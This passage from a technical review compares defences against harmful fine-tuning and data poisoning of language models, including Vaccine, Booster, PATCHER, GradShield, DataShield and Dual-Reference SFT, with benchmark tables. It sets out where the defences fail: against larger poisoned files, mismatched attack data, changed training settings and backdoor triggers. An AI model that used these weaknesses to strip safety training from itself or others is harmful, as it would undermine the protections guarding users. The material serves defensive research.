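| Ordinary alignment | 1.3% | 21.9% | 33.7% | 49.3% | 61.7% |
| Vaccine | 1.3% | 12.1% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 55.2% |
| Booster | 1.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 25.5% |

Booster did much better than Vaccine, but its protection weakened as the number of harmful examples grew. Booster's harmful score rose from 3.8% to 50.9% when the fine-tuning file grew from 500 to 2,500 examples, with the poison ratio fixed at 10%.

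These experiments also hint that, when the poison has no trigger, the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the file. Without a defence, 200 harmful examples gave a harmful score of 61.7% in a file of 1,000 and 74.0% in a file of 2,000. With Booster, the scores were 25.5% and 33.6%. The scores rose even though doubling the file halved the poison ratio. This evidence is not conclusive, because the larger file also meant more training updates, and film reviews may do unusually little to counteract poison.

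Booster can make a model more vulnerable if the developer sets it up badly. When Huang's team simulated the attack with only five harmful examples, the harmful score reached 65.9%, about twice the undefended figure. With fifty examples, it fell to 5.1%. A simulated step five times the default length produced a harmful score of 72.4%.

### Safer content or firmer refusals

Since Vaccine perturbs embeddings and Booster perturbs weights, a developer can use both at once. Huang's team tried this in 2024 with only 500 alignment examples. The combination had an average harmful score of 41.2%, compared with 45.1% for Booster alone and 62.1% for Vaccine alone.

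In September 2026, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, built a similar hybrid called VaccineBooster and asked what each half contributes. Every training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short way towards lower harmful loss, compute the gradient again, and put the weights back.
3. Find the worst shift of the embeddings for a batch of refusals, and compute the safety gradient with that shift in place.
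4. Take the difference between the two harmful gradients, multiply it by λ, add it to the safety gradient and update the weights.

Akram and colleagues measured refusals and harmful content separately, which a single safety score can conflate. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model explicitly declines. The moderation score, from OpenAI's moderation service, rates how harmful the text is, whether or not it contains a refusal. A model that answers dangerous questions with harmless rambling would therefore have a low refusal rate but do well on the moderation score.

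They aligned Llama-2-7B with each method and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples, with no harmless data mixed in:

| After the attack | Refusal rate | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 50% | 0.401 |
| Hybrid | 20% | 0.315 |

The hybrid produced the safest content and Booster kept the most refusals. Akram and colleagues suggest that perturbing embeddings mainly makes the content safer, while perturbing weights mainly preserves refusals. The claim about embeddings has some support. When they made the embedding perturbation eight times as strong, the moderation score fell from 0.340 to 0.221, though not steadily.

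The second half has very little support. The test used ten prompts, so the refusal rates of 50% for the Booster-only model and 20% for the hybrid represent five refusals and two, and a second run of the same hybrid gave four. Raising λ a thousandfold left the refusal rate between 30% and 40%. The default λ was 0.001, whereas the original Booster used 5. If the Booster-only model also used that default, its weight perturbation was 5,000 times weaker than intended, and the model was probably close to an ordinarily aligned one. Ordinary alignment alone might then explain its five refusals, but Akram and colleagues did not test an undefended baseline, which could have settled this.

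### PATCHER and the longer simulated attack

One short step is a crude stand-in for an attacker who trains for thousands. In June, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which simulates hundreds of steps and lets the simulated attacker change all the weights. An earlier method, TAR, also simulated attacks of many steps, but it ran a new one for every update of the defended model, which is very expensive. PATCHER uses each attack many times:

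1. Copy the current model and train the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference, δ, is called the attack vector.
3. Train the original model on refusals for 1,000 steps, adding the same δ each time, with the loss

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

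4. Discard δ, attack the improved model, and repeat until there have been 15 rounds.

The first half of the loss trains the model to refuse after the attack has shifted its weights, and the second half keeps it refusing when its weights have not been shifted. The whole procedure takes 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

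An attack vector goes stale as the model changes, so the team worked out how much error this causes. Let σ be the relative error between the gradient PATCHER uses and the one it would ideally use. If the real attack lasts *T* steps, the simulated one is *d* steps shorter and the learning rate η is small, then σ is at most about

$$\eta\,(aT + bd)$$

The constant *a* limits how quickly the gradient of the harmful loss can change. The constant *b* combines a similar limit for the safety loss with a limit on how large the harmful gradient is relative to the safety gradient. A longer simulated attack reduces *d*, which shrinks the second term in the bracket. The first term remains even when the two attacks are equally long. Reusing δ for *k* steps adds an error proportional to η²*k*, which is small when *k* is moderate.

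PATCHER's protection improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, but little after that. Reusing each vector for 200, 500 and 1,000 steps gave attack success rates (ASRs) of 8.8%, 11.0% and 18.2% on one set of harmful requests. The main experiments reused each vector for 1,000 steps, so their results don't reflect PATCHER's best performance.

### PATCHER's results

The team used three small models that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training yet. It aligned them with PATCHER, with Vaccine, Booster or TAR, or with ordinary training on the same refusals. The test attack then updated all the weights, using 200 harmful BeaverTails examples among 800 maths problems. These are average ASRs over three sets of harmful requests:

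| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 51.1% | 54.4% | 76.8% |
| Vaccine | 64.3% | 60.4% | 80.8% |
| Booster | 54.9% | 53.4% | 76.8% |
| TAR | 88.1% | 88.1% | 73.9% |
| PATCHER | 20.9% | 28.2% | 46.0% |

PATCHER was clearly the best defence, although the Llama model it protected still complied with nearly half the requests after the attack. TAR's scores on the two Qwen models may understate how well it works, because the team cut its training to 250 updates to match the other methods' budgets.

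PATCHER also remained effective across poison ratios. Averaged over all the ratios tested, its ASR was 44% to 59% lower than that of ordinary alignment, depending on the set of requests, and the advantage was clearest at ratios between 5% and 50%. Training for longer on the same file did not eliminate this advantage, but a larger file weakened the defence, as it had weakened Booster.

The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on which language model judges the answers. Qwen3-Max, the judge for the figures above, gave PATCHER an ASR on the smallest model that was 59% lower than that of ordinary alignment. When four other language models graded the same experiment, the difference was only 22% to 27%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, gave 16.9% for PATCHER and 21.6% for ordinary alignment. All four ranked PATCHER first, but they found far fewer fully harmful answers from the undefended model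 than Qwen3-Max did.

The team also had a student label 650 answers by hand. The student labelled 137 of them harmful and Qwen3-Max labelled 139, which suggests that Qwen3-Max's overall rate is about right. But the paper doesn't break these labels down by defence, so we can't tell whether Qwen3-Max was too harsh on the undefended model.

### When the real attacker differs from the simulated one

All of these defences assume that the real attack will resemble the simulated one, and they are usually tested on attacks that do. In Booster's experiments and PATCHER's main test, the simulated and real attackers drew different examples from the same collection, BeaverTails. PATCHER's error bound relies on a stronger assumption, that both attackers use the same data and learning rate.

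The team then switched the real attacker to other collections while the simulated one kept using BeaverTails:

| Source of the real attack data | Ordinary alignment | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (same lead author as BeaverTails) | 55.6% | 34.6% |
| An unrelated public collection | 57.5% | 48.1% |

PATCHER reduced the attack success rate every time, but the relative reduction shrank from 59% to 38% and then to 16%. The results on the unrelated collection are probably the best guide to what a developer should expect.

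In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested older methods under a similar mismatch, with the provider's harmful data drawn from one collection and the customer's from BeaverTails. The final harmful score was 60.9% for Vaccine, 58.1% for Booster and 57.2% for RepNoise, which tries to turn the model's representations of harmful text into noise. They conclude that such methods overfit to the provider's data.

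That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. They did not rerun the three methods with matching data or include an undefended model. Elsewhere they report a harmful score of 75.2% for undefended fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If that is a fair baseline, the three defences lowered the score by 14 to 18 points.

The PATCHER paper also tests attackers who vary the benign data in the file. When general instructions replaced the maths problems, the attack success rate against PATCHER doubled to 42.8%, and with coding tasks it was 36.2%. With ordinary alignment, it was just under 49% in both cases. These mixes can arise without an adaptive attacker, because honest customers routinely upload instructions and code, and one of their files could easily include a poisoned contribution.

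Across different training settings, PATCHER's attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 4.0% to 64.4%. Under every setting it was lower than the ASR of ordinary alignment, which reached 79.9% in the worst case. In four tests that changed the loss, PATCHER's ASR ranged from 28.1% to 44.6%, and ordinary alignment did better in two of them. PATCHER still had the lower ASR when the order of the harmful and harmless examples changed.

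These tests are more demanding than most in this field, but they covered only a fixed list of variations. An attacker who searched for the worst combination would presumably find something worse than 64.4%. The developers suggest simulating attackers with several learning rates and losses, which should help against those particular changes, but defenders would still have to guess what an attacker will do.

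### Computing cost and lost learning

The developer runs an alignment-stage defence once per model, however many customers later fine-tune it, and the defence doesn't slow down their jobs. In PATCHER's tests, ordinary alignment took 1.00 hour, Vaccine 1.33, PATCHER 2.25, TAR 2.50 and Booster 3.32. A version of PATCHER that attacks and defends at the same time on separate processors took 1.55 hours, but used about 91 gigabytes of memory in total instead of 44.

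Memory is a smaller problem for Vaccine than the follow-up *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) suggests. *Targeted Vaccine* proposes perturbing only selected layers, arguing that perturbing all of them takes a lot of memory. However, the Vaccine, Booster and PATCHER papers report at most 1.2 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 17 to 49 gigabytes for ordinary alignment of the same models.

A more serious drawback is that a model trained to resist harmful changes may resist useful ones too. In Booster's original tests, defended models learned film-review and maths tasks slightly better than undefended ones. Booster did much worse in PATCHER's tests with LoRA adapters. After fine-tuning on mostly maths data, the smallest Qwen model solved between 2.4% and 8.0% of maths problems with Booster, compared with 9.0% to 16.0% after ordinary alignment.

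PATCHER reached 16.6% to 23.0% with adapters and 29.6% when the customer's training could change all the weights. Its developers think this gap arises because small, low-rank updates can't teach much to a model that has learned to ignore small changes. That explanation fits Booster better than PATCHER, because with adapters PATCHER did at least as well as ordinary alignment. Still, most fine-tuning services would want to use adapters, so a provider should test adapter training on its own customers' tasks before adopting either method.

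### When the attacker has the weights

Alignment-stage defences matter most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot defend them after release. PATCHER was built for this case. Vaccine's and Booster's original experiments trained only adapters, but an attacker with the weights can train all the parameters.

But this attacker also chooses the data, the settings and the loss. For an open-weight release of the smallest Qwen model, the 64.4% from the worst setting is therefore more relevant than the 20.9% from the default attack, and even the 64.4% comes from an attack of limited length. PATCHER may still increase the data or computing an attacker needs, which is useful if the alternative is no defence.

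A hosted service is better placed to use the same defence. It can set the learning rate and the loss itself, which rules out several of the changes that hurt PATCHER most, although the customer still decides what is in the training file.

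## Filtering the training data

Before training on a customer's file, a provider can check whether any of the examples contain harmful content, such as a request for malware answered with working code. It can also check whether training on an example would weaken the model's refusals, and whether the dataset as a whole looks abnormal, for instance because an odd phrase appears in hundreds of unrelated answers. These checks can give different results, since examples with harmless content can still weaken refusals, and a file of medical notes may look very unusual without doing any damage.

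### Content filters

A content filter is usually a classifier that its developers have trained on text labelled as safe or harmful. It estimates how likely each example is to be harmful, and the provider drops those above some threshold. *GradShield* compares two common ones, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard. Each test file held 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries and 100 damaging examples of a single kind. After filtering, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its attack success rate (ASR):

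| Damaging examples in the file | No filter | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions with answers | 98% | 75% | 7% |
| Milder toxic conversations | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| Harmless-looking examples | 75% | 29% | 53% |

Llama Guard worked well against the openly harmful questions but failed to prevent most of the damage from the harmless-looking examples. The moderation service prevented more of that damage, which is odd because its scores for those examples were similar to its scores for ordinary data. These results are averages over five runs, and Llama Guard's varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The rise from 16% to 21% in the middle row is probably noise, since the test used only 100 harmful requests.

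A provider can also use a general language model to judge whether each example would be harmful to train on. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, on film reviews with a tenth of the data poisoned. The harmful score was 35.2%, no better than the 33.7% for undefended fine-tuning, and task accuracy was 90.0% instead of 93.1%. They attribute the high harmful score to harmful examples the filter missed, and the lower accuracy to good examples it removed.

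### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 examples are harmful, and that a filter removes 95% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 200 | 9,800 |
| Removed | 190 | 98 |
| Left for training | 10 | 9,702 |

The poison ratio falls from 2% to about 0.1%, which is a twentyfold improvement for a file of any size if the outcome depends on the share of harmful examples. The experiments with triggers suggest that it depends on their number instead, in which case the size of the file matters a great deal. A file of 100,000 examples with the same 2% of poison would still have 100 harmful examples after the same filter, also about 0.1% of what is left. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their triggered attacks on Llama gives an ASR of about 11% for the smaller file and 86% for the larger one. The filter would have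 to remove 99.5% of the harmful examples in the larger file to get them down to 10.

Those percentages are rough, since other models and training settings would give different ones. But a provider that advertises a filter's detection rate tells its customers little about the result unless it also limits the size of the file.

False alarms tend to fall on text that resembles harmful text, so losing 98 of 9,800 good examples can matter, though it would be trivial if the filter chose them at random. A poison control centre, for example, might lose a good part of the data it most wanted the model to learn. A customer with a clean file of 10,000 examples would lose 100 of them for no benefit.

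The 95% is also only an average over the developers' test data, and an adaptive attacker would probably get more past the filter.

### GradShield

GradShield addresses the second question, whether training on an example would weaken the model's safety. Ideally, the score of an example would be the safety of a model trained without it, minus the safety of a model trained with it. Computing that would take a separate fine-tuning run for every example, several times over to average out chance. GradShield estimates it from two gradients instead:

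$$\text{score}(x) = g\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)\big) \cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the aligned model before fine-tuning, *L* is the training loss on example *x*, and *g* converts the gradient into the update that the training algorithm would make. *S* roughly measures safety. To compute it, the provider gives the model a harmful test prompt and takes the raw score for beginning the reply with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", minus the raw score for beginning with "Sure".

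Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to *g*, so a small step of size η changes *S* by about −η times the score. Suppose a model has two weights and its safety gradient is (0, 3). An example with *g* = (1, 2) scores 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, so training on it lowers *S* by about 6η. An example with *g* = (2, 0.1) moves the weights nearly as far but scores only 0.3.

The developers prove that a dot product of this kind approximates the ideal score when the learning rate is small. Their theorem averages over all the weights the model passes through during training and over a set of harmful prompts, whereas the practical version uses only the starting weights and a single prompt. To support using a single prompt, they report that scores from one prompt had a correlation of 0.92 with the average scores from nine others. The starting model must be well aligned. When they computed the scores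 with a model already trained on harmful data, the filter stopped separating good examples from bad ones.

A score still needs a threshold, and the provider doesn't know how many harmful examples a file contains. GradShield finds the threshold by trial:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole file and test its safety. If it passes, release it without filtering anything.
2. If it fails, score every example using the original aligned model.
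3. Fit one bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, put the threshold at the top of the lower-scoring group. Otherwise put it two standard deviations above the mean.
4. Remove the examples above the threshold, fine-tune a fresh copy of the aligned model on the rest, and test its safety and its performance on the task.
5. If it is still unsafe, fit the curves again to the remaining examples and lower the threshold. If it does badly at the task, raise the threshold. Reject the job if no threshold works within a set number of rounds.

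One round of filtering was enough for most of the experiments. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1%, 6% and 1% on the three kinds of damaging data in the first table, and to 7% when the developers altered the harmful answers to try to mislead their safety measure.

They then kept the file at 1,000 examples and varied how many were openly harmful:

| Harmful share | Undefended ASR | After one round | After two rounds |
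|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

At 90%, the first round had almost no effect, and the second reduced the ASR to 25%, compared with 97% without a defence. The abstract's claim that GradShield keeps the ASR below 6% therefore doesn't hold for this file, and it holds for the files with 50% and 70% only after a second round.

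The first round probably failed because most of the examples in the file were harmful, so their scores did not stand out. A threshold based on the spread of the scores works best when harmful examples are a distinct minority. A third round might have removed the remaining harmful examples, but the procedure also allows a provider to reject a file, which would be reasonable when nine-tenths of it is harmful. Somewhat surprisingly, at most 100 harmless examples were enough for the model to learn to summarise dialogues about as well as in the other tests.

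The procedure adds little computation for honest customers whose models pass the first safety test. If a model fails, scoring the file takes about as long as one pass of training, which adds 25% to a four-pass job, and each round of filtering requires another fine-tuning run. Starting with a safety test is a serious weakness against backdoors, because a backdoored model can pass the test, and GradShield then never scores the file. The paper states that it assumes an accurate safety test and does not cover backdoors.

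It is also unclear how well GradShield handles ordinary benign drift. If nearly every example does a little damage, the scores may form a single bell curve, and a threshold two standard deviations above the mean would remove only 2% or 3% of the examples. The experiments didn't test this case, because they always included a batch of distinctly damaging examples.

### Learning a weight for each example

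Hu and colleagues avoid the threshold altogether. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) keeps every example but learns how much each should count. It gives example *i* an adjustable number $w_i$ and converts all these numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

The model trains on the provider's safety examples and the weighted customer examples together. After each update, BDS compares the loss on each customer example, $\ell_i$, with the weighted average loss, and changes $w_i$ in proportion to

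$$-\sigma_i \left( \ell_i - \sum_k \sigma_k \ell_k \right)$$

An example loses weight if its loss is above average and gains weight if its loss is below average. For instance, if four examples have equal weights of 0.25 and losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.5, the average loss is 1.0. Before multiplying by the step size, the number that determines the last example's weight changes by −0.25 × 1.5 = −0.375, and the number for the first changes by 0.25 × 0.6 = +0.15.

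Harmful examples tend to keep a high loss because the model is also learning refusals that contradict the harmful answers. Their weights shrink, so the model learns less from them and their loss stays high. The method also adds a little random noise to each update. In theory, the final weights are then a sample from the probability distribution of plausible weights given the two datasets, which makes the method Bayesian.

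This method works only if the weights compete, so that raising one example's weight lowers the others. When Hu and colleagues instead gave each example an independent weight between 0 and 1, every weight could only fall. With a tenth of the data poisoned, the harmful score was 16.7% with independent weights and 1.2% with competing ones.

On film reviews, BDS kept the harmful score between 1.1% and 1.6% at every poison ratio from 0 to 0.9. Booster, the alignment-stage defence that had already weakened at 20% poison, reached 77.2% when half the file was harmful. When the number of harmful examples grew to 3,000 in a file of 10,000, BDS's harmful score was 1.3%. Its score was at most 1.9% when the harmful examples and the provider's safety data came from different collections.

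The safety examples alone seem to account for most of the reduction in harmful score, and the weights then remove most of what remains. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the same safety and customer data without any weighting. At 30% poison, its harmful score was 11.2%, compared with 1.2% for the full method. No figure is available for an undefended model at that ratio, but at 20% poison its score was already 61.7%.

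BDS fails without the safety data. At 10% poison, the harmful score was 77.9%, far higher than when an aligned model is fine-tuned with no defence. Harmful answers no longer conflict with anything the model is learning, so their loss falls and BDS does not reduce their weight. BDS also seems to do its safety training during the customer's fine-tuning job, in which case removing the safety data leaves the model with hardly any alignment to protect.

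A file that contains only harmful examples poses a different problem. The weights must still add up to one, so the harmful examples receive all the weight. Hu and colleagues report a harmful score of 1.8% for such a file, but they used 5,000 safety examples instead of the usual 1,000.

A high loss can also mean that a good example is difficult or unusual. This didn't hurt accuracy in Hu and colleagues' tests, where the model trained with BDS solved 18.3% of the maths problems and the undefended model solved 15.2%. Over-refusal is more of a worry, because a model trained with BDS fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts in a standard test. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the original model's poor understanding of language, but they give no figure for that model, so the safety training could equally be responsible.

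### Scores built for harmless data

Several filters target harmless examples that cause drift. Two of them, published by separate teams in the summer of 2026, are both named DataShield.

The June version, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, starts from a finding much like that of Guo and colleagues, that a drifted model still recognises harmful requests but complies more readily. The team took 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and recorded the model's internal activations for both. The average difference at one layer gives a "compliance direction" *v*. An example's score is then

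$$\text{score}(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big) \cdot v$$

where *h*(*y*′) is the average activation for the answer in the training file and *h*(*y*) the activation for the answer the model would have given by itself. To save time, the team approximates *h*(*y*) by the activation at the end of the prompt. A high score means that the example pulls the model towards compliance.

Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 2,000 of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. These are the attack success rates on one set of harmful requests:

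| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | Riskiest 2,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

Filtering helped every time, but usually left the model far less safe than it was before fine-tuning. The scores rank examples well. Llama-3.1 had an ASR of 84.8% after training on the 1,000 riskiest Dolly examples and 3.3% after training on the 1,000 safest. But the 80% of examples that the filter keeps still carry a good deal of risk. The table leaves out Qwen2.5 on Dolly because the paper's unfiltered results for it match, in all three figures, those of a different filter on Llama-3, so one of the two sets is probably a copying mistake.

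An example's risk depends on the model, so the July version, *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), scores each example with three models from different developers. For each model, it finds 16 activation directions typical of harmful answers and 16 typical of safe ones. The model's score is the share of the example's squared activation length that lies along the harmful directions minus the share along the safe ones, so shares of 60% and 45% give a score of 0.15. The final score is the average over the three models.

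The provider can then reuse these scores for a model that was not involved in computing them. Wu and colleagues tested four such models on Alpaca and Dolly. Across all their tests, the ASR averaged 48% with no filter, 42% after removing a random fifth of the data and 15% after removing the riskiest fifth. Scoring about 14,000 examples took 64 minutes, compared with 503 minutes for the gradient method of He and colleagues on a 27-billion-parameter model.

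Parameter-based risk scoring, from *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, works with weights instead of activations. Its developers fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on safety preferences. The two resulting changes in the weights define a danger direction *d* and a safety direction *s*. They found that training on harmless data moved the weights steadily along *d* and hardly at all along *s*. An example's score adds up, over the weight matrices *m*,

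$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_m \big( u_m(x) \cdot d_m - u_m(x) \cdot s_m \big)$$

where $u_m(x)$ is the update that the example would cause, scaled to length one. The scaling matters because short answers otherwise get inflated scores.

To test the ranking, the developers took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate Qwen3-8B on each. With Dolly, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rate fell at every step in 10 of their 12 tests, and no rival method came close to that. This helps a provider choose a threshold, because it can see roughly how much safety it gains by discarding more data. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-parameter model.

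All three methods were built for harmless data and tested on Alpaca and Dolly without deliberate poison. They should give openly harmful examples high scores, because each uses harmful answers to define what counts as risky, but results from SEAL, an older filter, are a reason for caution. Reddy and colleagues describe SEAL as learning which examples to keep by checking their effect on a set of safe data. In Zhang's tests on harmless Alpaca data, it reduced Llama-3.1's ASR from 61.8% to 42.5%. In GradShield's test with 100 openly harmful examples, the ASR was 98% with or without SEAL. GradShield's developers ran that comparison themselves and may not have found SEAL's best settings, but it shows that a filter that clearly reduces drift can still fail against poison.

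Both DataShield papers remove a fixed fifth of the data, which would also be a poor rule for poisoned files. If 3,000 of 10,000 examples were harmful, even a perfect ranking would leave 1,000 of them in the file. If none were, the customer would lose 2,000 harmless examples.

### Checking the dataset as a whole

Some patterns are visible only across many examples. A provider can compare how often each word occurs in the file and in a trusted dataset, group the examples by their internal representations and look for an unusual cluster, or search for outliers. Nobody has to decide in advance what harmful content looks like, so these checks could reveal a repeated trigger in otherwise ordinary text.

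Outlier detection can flag harmless examples, and it misses poison that is common enough not to look unusual. Hu and colleagues tested an outlier detector called SAFT on their film reviews. With 10% of the data poisoned, the fine-tuned model's harmful score was 27.6%, only slightly below the 33.7% without a defence, and SAFT also lowered task accuracy by nearly two points. Whole-file checks suit an honest customer better than a provider, because the customer knows what the data should look like.

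Most of these filters keep or discard whole examples. Wu's team also tried masking only the risky parts of an answer, and *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) argues for working on single tokens during training. Finer filtering won't catch everything either. Draganov and colleagues report poisoning that survived all eleven data-level defences they tested, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well.

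## Constraining what the model learns during fine-tuning

Filters screen examples before training starts. A provider can instead accept the whole file and limit what the model learns from its harmful parts, but only if the provider controls the training job.

### Comparing two reference models at every token

In June 2026, *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* proposed Dual-Reference SFT (supervised fine-tuning) to handle training examples that contain both useful and harmful material. Content filters catch these less reliably than openly harmful examples. Dropping such an example loses the useful part, and keeping it teaches the harmful part, so the method works on individual tokens.

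The provider needs two extra versions of the model, both of which stay fixed during the customer's fine-tuning job. The safe reference is the aligned model. To make the unsafe reference, the provider trains a copy of the aligned model for one pass over 2,500 harmful answers, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The two references assign similar probabilities to the tokens of an ordinary answer, but the unsafe reference assigns much higher probabilities to the tokens of a harmful one. A large gap between the two probabilities therefore suggests that a token is harmful.

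Let *s* be the probability of a target token under the safe reference and *u* its probability under the unsafe one. The control function is

$$\eta = 1 - 4\,\min\!\left(\frac{s}{s+u},\ \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

(Here η is not a step size.) It equals −1 when the token is at least as likely under the safe reference, and approaches 1 as the unsafe reference comes to favour it more strongly. The update from that token is then

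$$\sigma\big(\beta(\eta\, r_u - r_s)\big)\,(1-\eta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

The last factor is the update that ordinary fine-tuning would make. The terms $r_s$ and $r_u$ compare *s* and *u* with the current model's probability for the token, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developers set β to 0.001, which keeps the σ factor very close to ½, so the token gets about (1 − η)/2 of its normal update.

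Suppose a token has a probability of 0.02 under the safe reference and 0.40 under the unsafe one. Then *s*/(*s* + *u*) is 0.02/0.42, or about 0.048, and η is about 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. The token gets (1 − 0.81)/2 of its normal update, or about a tenth. If the two probabilities are equal, η is 1 − 4 × ½ = −1, and the token gets its full update. Small gaps reduce the update much less, so a token that is twice as likely under the unsafe reference still gets two thirds of its normal update.

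The formula comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A customer's file has no such pairs, so the two references take their place. But with β this small, most of the formula has little effect, and the method amounts to ordinary fine-tuning with a fixed weight on every token. Raising β a hundredfold lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in one test only from 14.3% to 13.4%, and reduced accuracy on maths problems by two points.

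The provider can compute all the weights before training begins. For Qwen2.5-7B on four high-end processors, training the unsafe reference took 62 seconds and scoring about 8,000 maths problems took 52.

### Plain poison and mixed samples

The developers tested the method on three small chat models, usually training all the weights. A version of GPT-4 judged the answers.

| ASR, undefended → Dual-Reference SFT | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
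|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful data, tested on HEx-PHI | 87.8% → 2.1% | 95.1% → 1.8% | 91.5% → 3.9% |
| Openly harmful data, BeaverTails | 62.5% → 14.3% | 63.6% → 17.0% | 64.5% → 8.8% |
| Mixed samples, maths | 42.2% → 1.3% | 81.2% → 33.3% | 91.5% → 42.0% |
| Mixed samples, dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 77.2% → 48.7% | 83.3% → 40.9% | 90.0% → 75.4% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | 22.1% → 2.1% | 20.5% → 14.2% | 24.8% → 13.6% |

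The result in the top row is impressive because Llama-2 was trained for 25 passes on files containing only harmful examples. Even a tenth of each update could have added up to a good deal of damage over that many passes, but evidently it didn't.

The method did much worse on mixed samples, the case it was meant for. It brought the ASR down to 3% or less in only two of nine such tests, both on Llama-2. Gemma still complied with three quarters of the harmful requests after training on the mixed Samsum data. The developers don't explain this result, but their plots suggest a possible reason, since η is high mainly on the opening tokens of a harmful answer. A harmful opening makes a harmful continuation likely under the safe reference too, so the gap closes and the model learns the later tokens almost normally. If so, the defence depends on the first few tokens, and anything that narrows the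 gap there would weaken it.

Mixed samples did less damage when there were fewer of them, but the defence still cut ASR by less than half. When they made up 5% of a maths file, Qwen's ASR was 51.5% without a defence and 29.6% with it. At 1%, the figures were 31.8% and 16.3%.

Dual-Reference SFT was also tested against a backdoor trigger planted in Llama-2 and Gemma. On requests without the trigger, every model had an attack success rate below 2%, defended or not. On triggered requests, the undefended models complied between 71.3% and 91.2% of the time, and Dual-Reference SFT reduced this to between 19.6% and 49.1%. It did better than the two other defences tested, but it did not remove the backdoor.

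The bottom row of the table shows benign drift, which the method reduced on all three models. This is a little surprising, because if the references agreed on harmless text, every token would get its full update and the model would drift exactly as before. Some tokens in ordinary summaries must therefore be more likely under the unsafe reference, at least for Llama-2, and limiting the updates from those tokens seems to help.

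The advantage over the rivals depends on the training settings. On openly harmful data, Lisa left Llama-2 with an ASR of 60.9%. An older method called Constrained SFT, which protects mainly the first few tokens of each answer, left it with 25.2%. When the developers raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, those figures fell to 17.8% and 6.1%, while Dual-Reference SFT stayed at 2.1%. (The paper's text describes the gradual start as making the two rivals less safe, which is the reverse of what its table records.)

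### What the unsafe reference has to cover

The method can hold back only what the unsafe reference has learned to produce. If an attacker teaches a kind of harm that was missing from the 2,500 examples, the two references may give similar probabilities, and the model will learn the harmful tokens like any others. If the references are identical, the developers say, the method becomes Constrained SFT. With β at 0.001, it would be closer to no defence at all, because the only remaining constraint would be so weak.

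The experiments give little evidence of how serious this is. The unsafe reference was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the attack data and test requests came from other datasets, so the method did generalise across datasets. But the datasets cover many of the same subjects, such as violence, drugs and financial crime. Cutting the 2,500 examples to 500 raised the ASR on BeaverTails only from 14.3% to 15.1%, and cutting them to 250 raised it to 19.8%. That test varied the amount of harmful data but didn't control which subjects it covered. A more informative test would remove whole categories of harm from the unsafe reference's training data and then attack with examples from those categories.

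The developers did not measure over-refusal. Dual-Reference SFT adds no refusals to the training data, so it should be less likely than Lisa to make a model overcautious. But like a content filter, it could deprive a poison control centre of useful material, since many useful tokens might be more likely under the unsafe reference than under the other one.

### Why an average can mislead

Dual-Reference SFT never checks during training whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Methods such as Lisa and SafeGrad use safety examples throughout training, but they generally rely on the average loss over those examples, which can hide serious failures, as in the A-GEM example.

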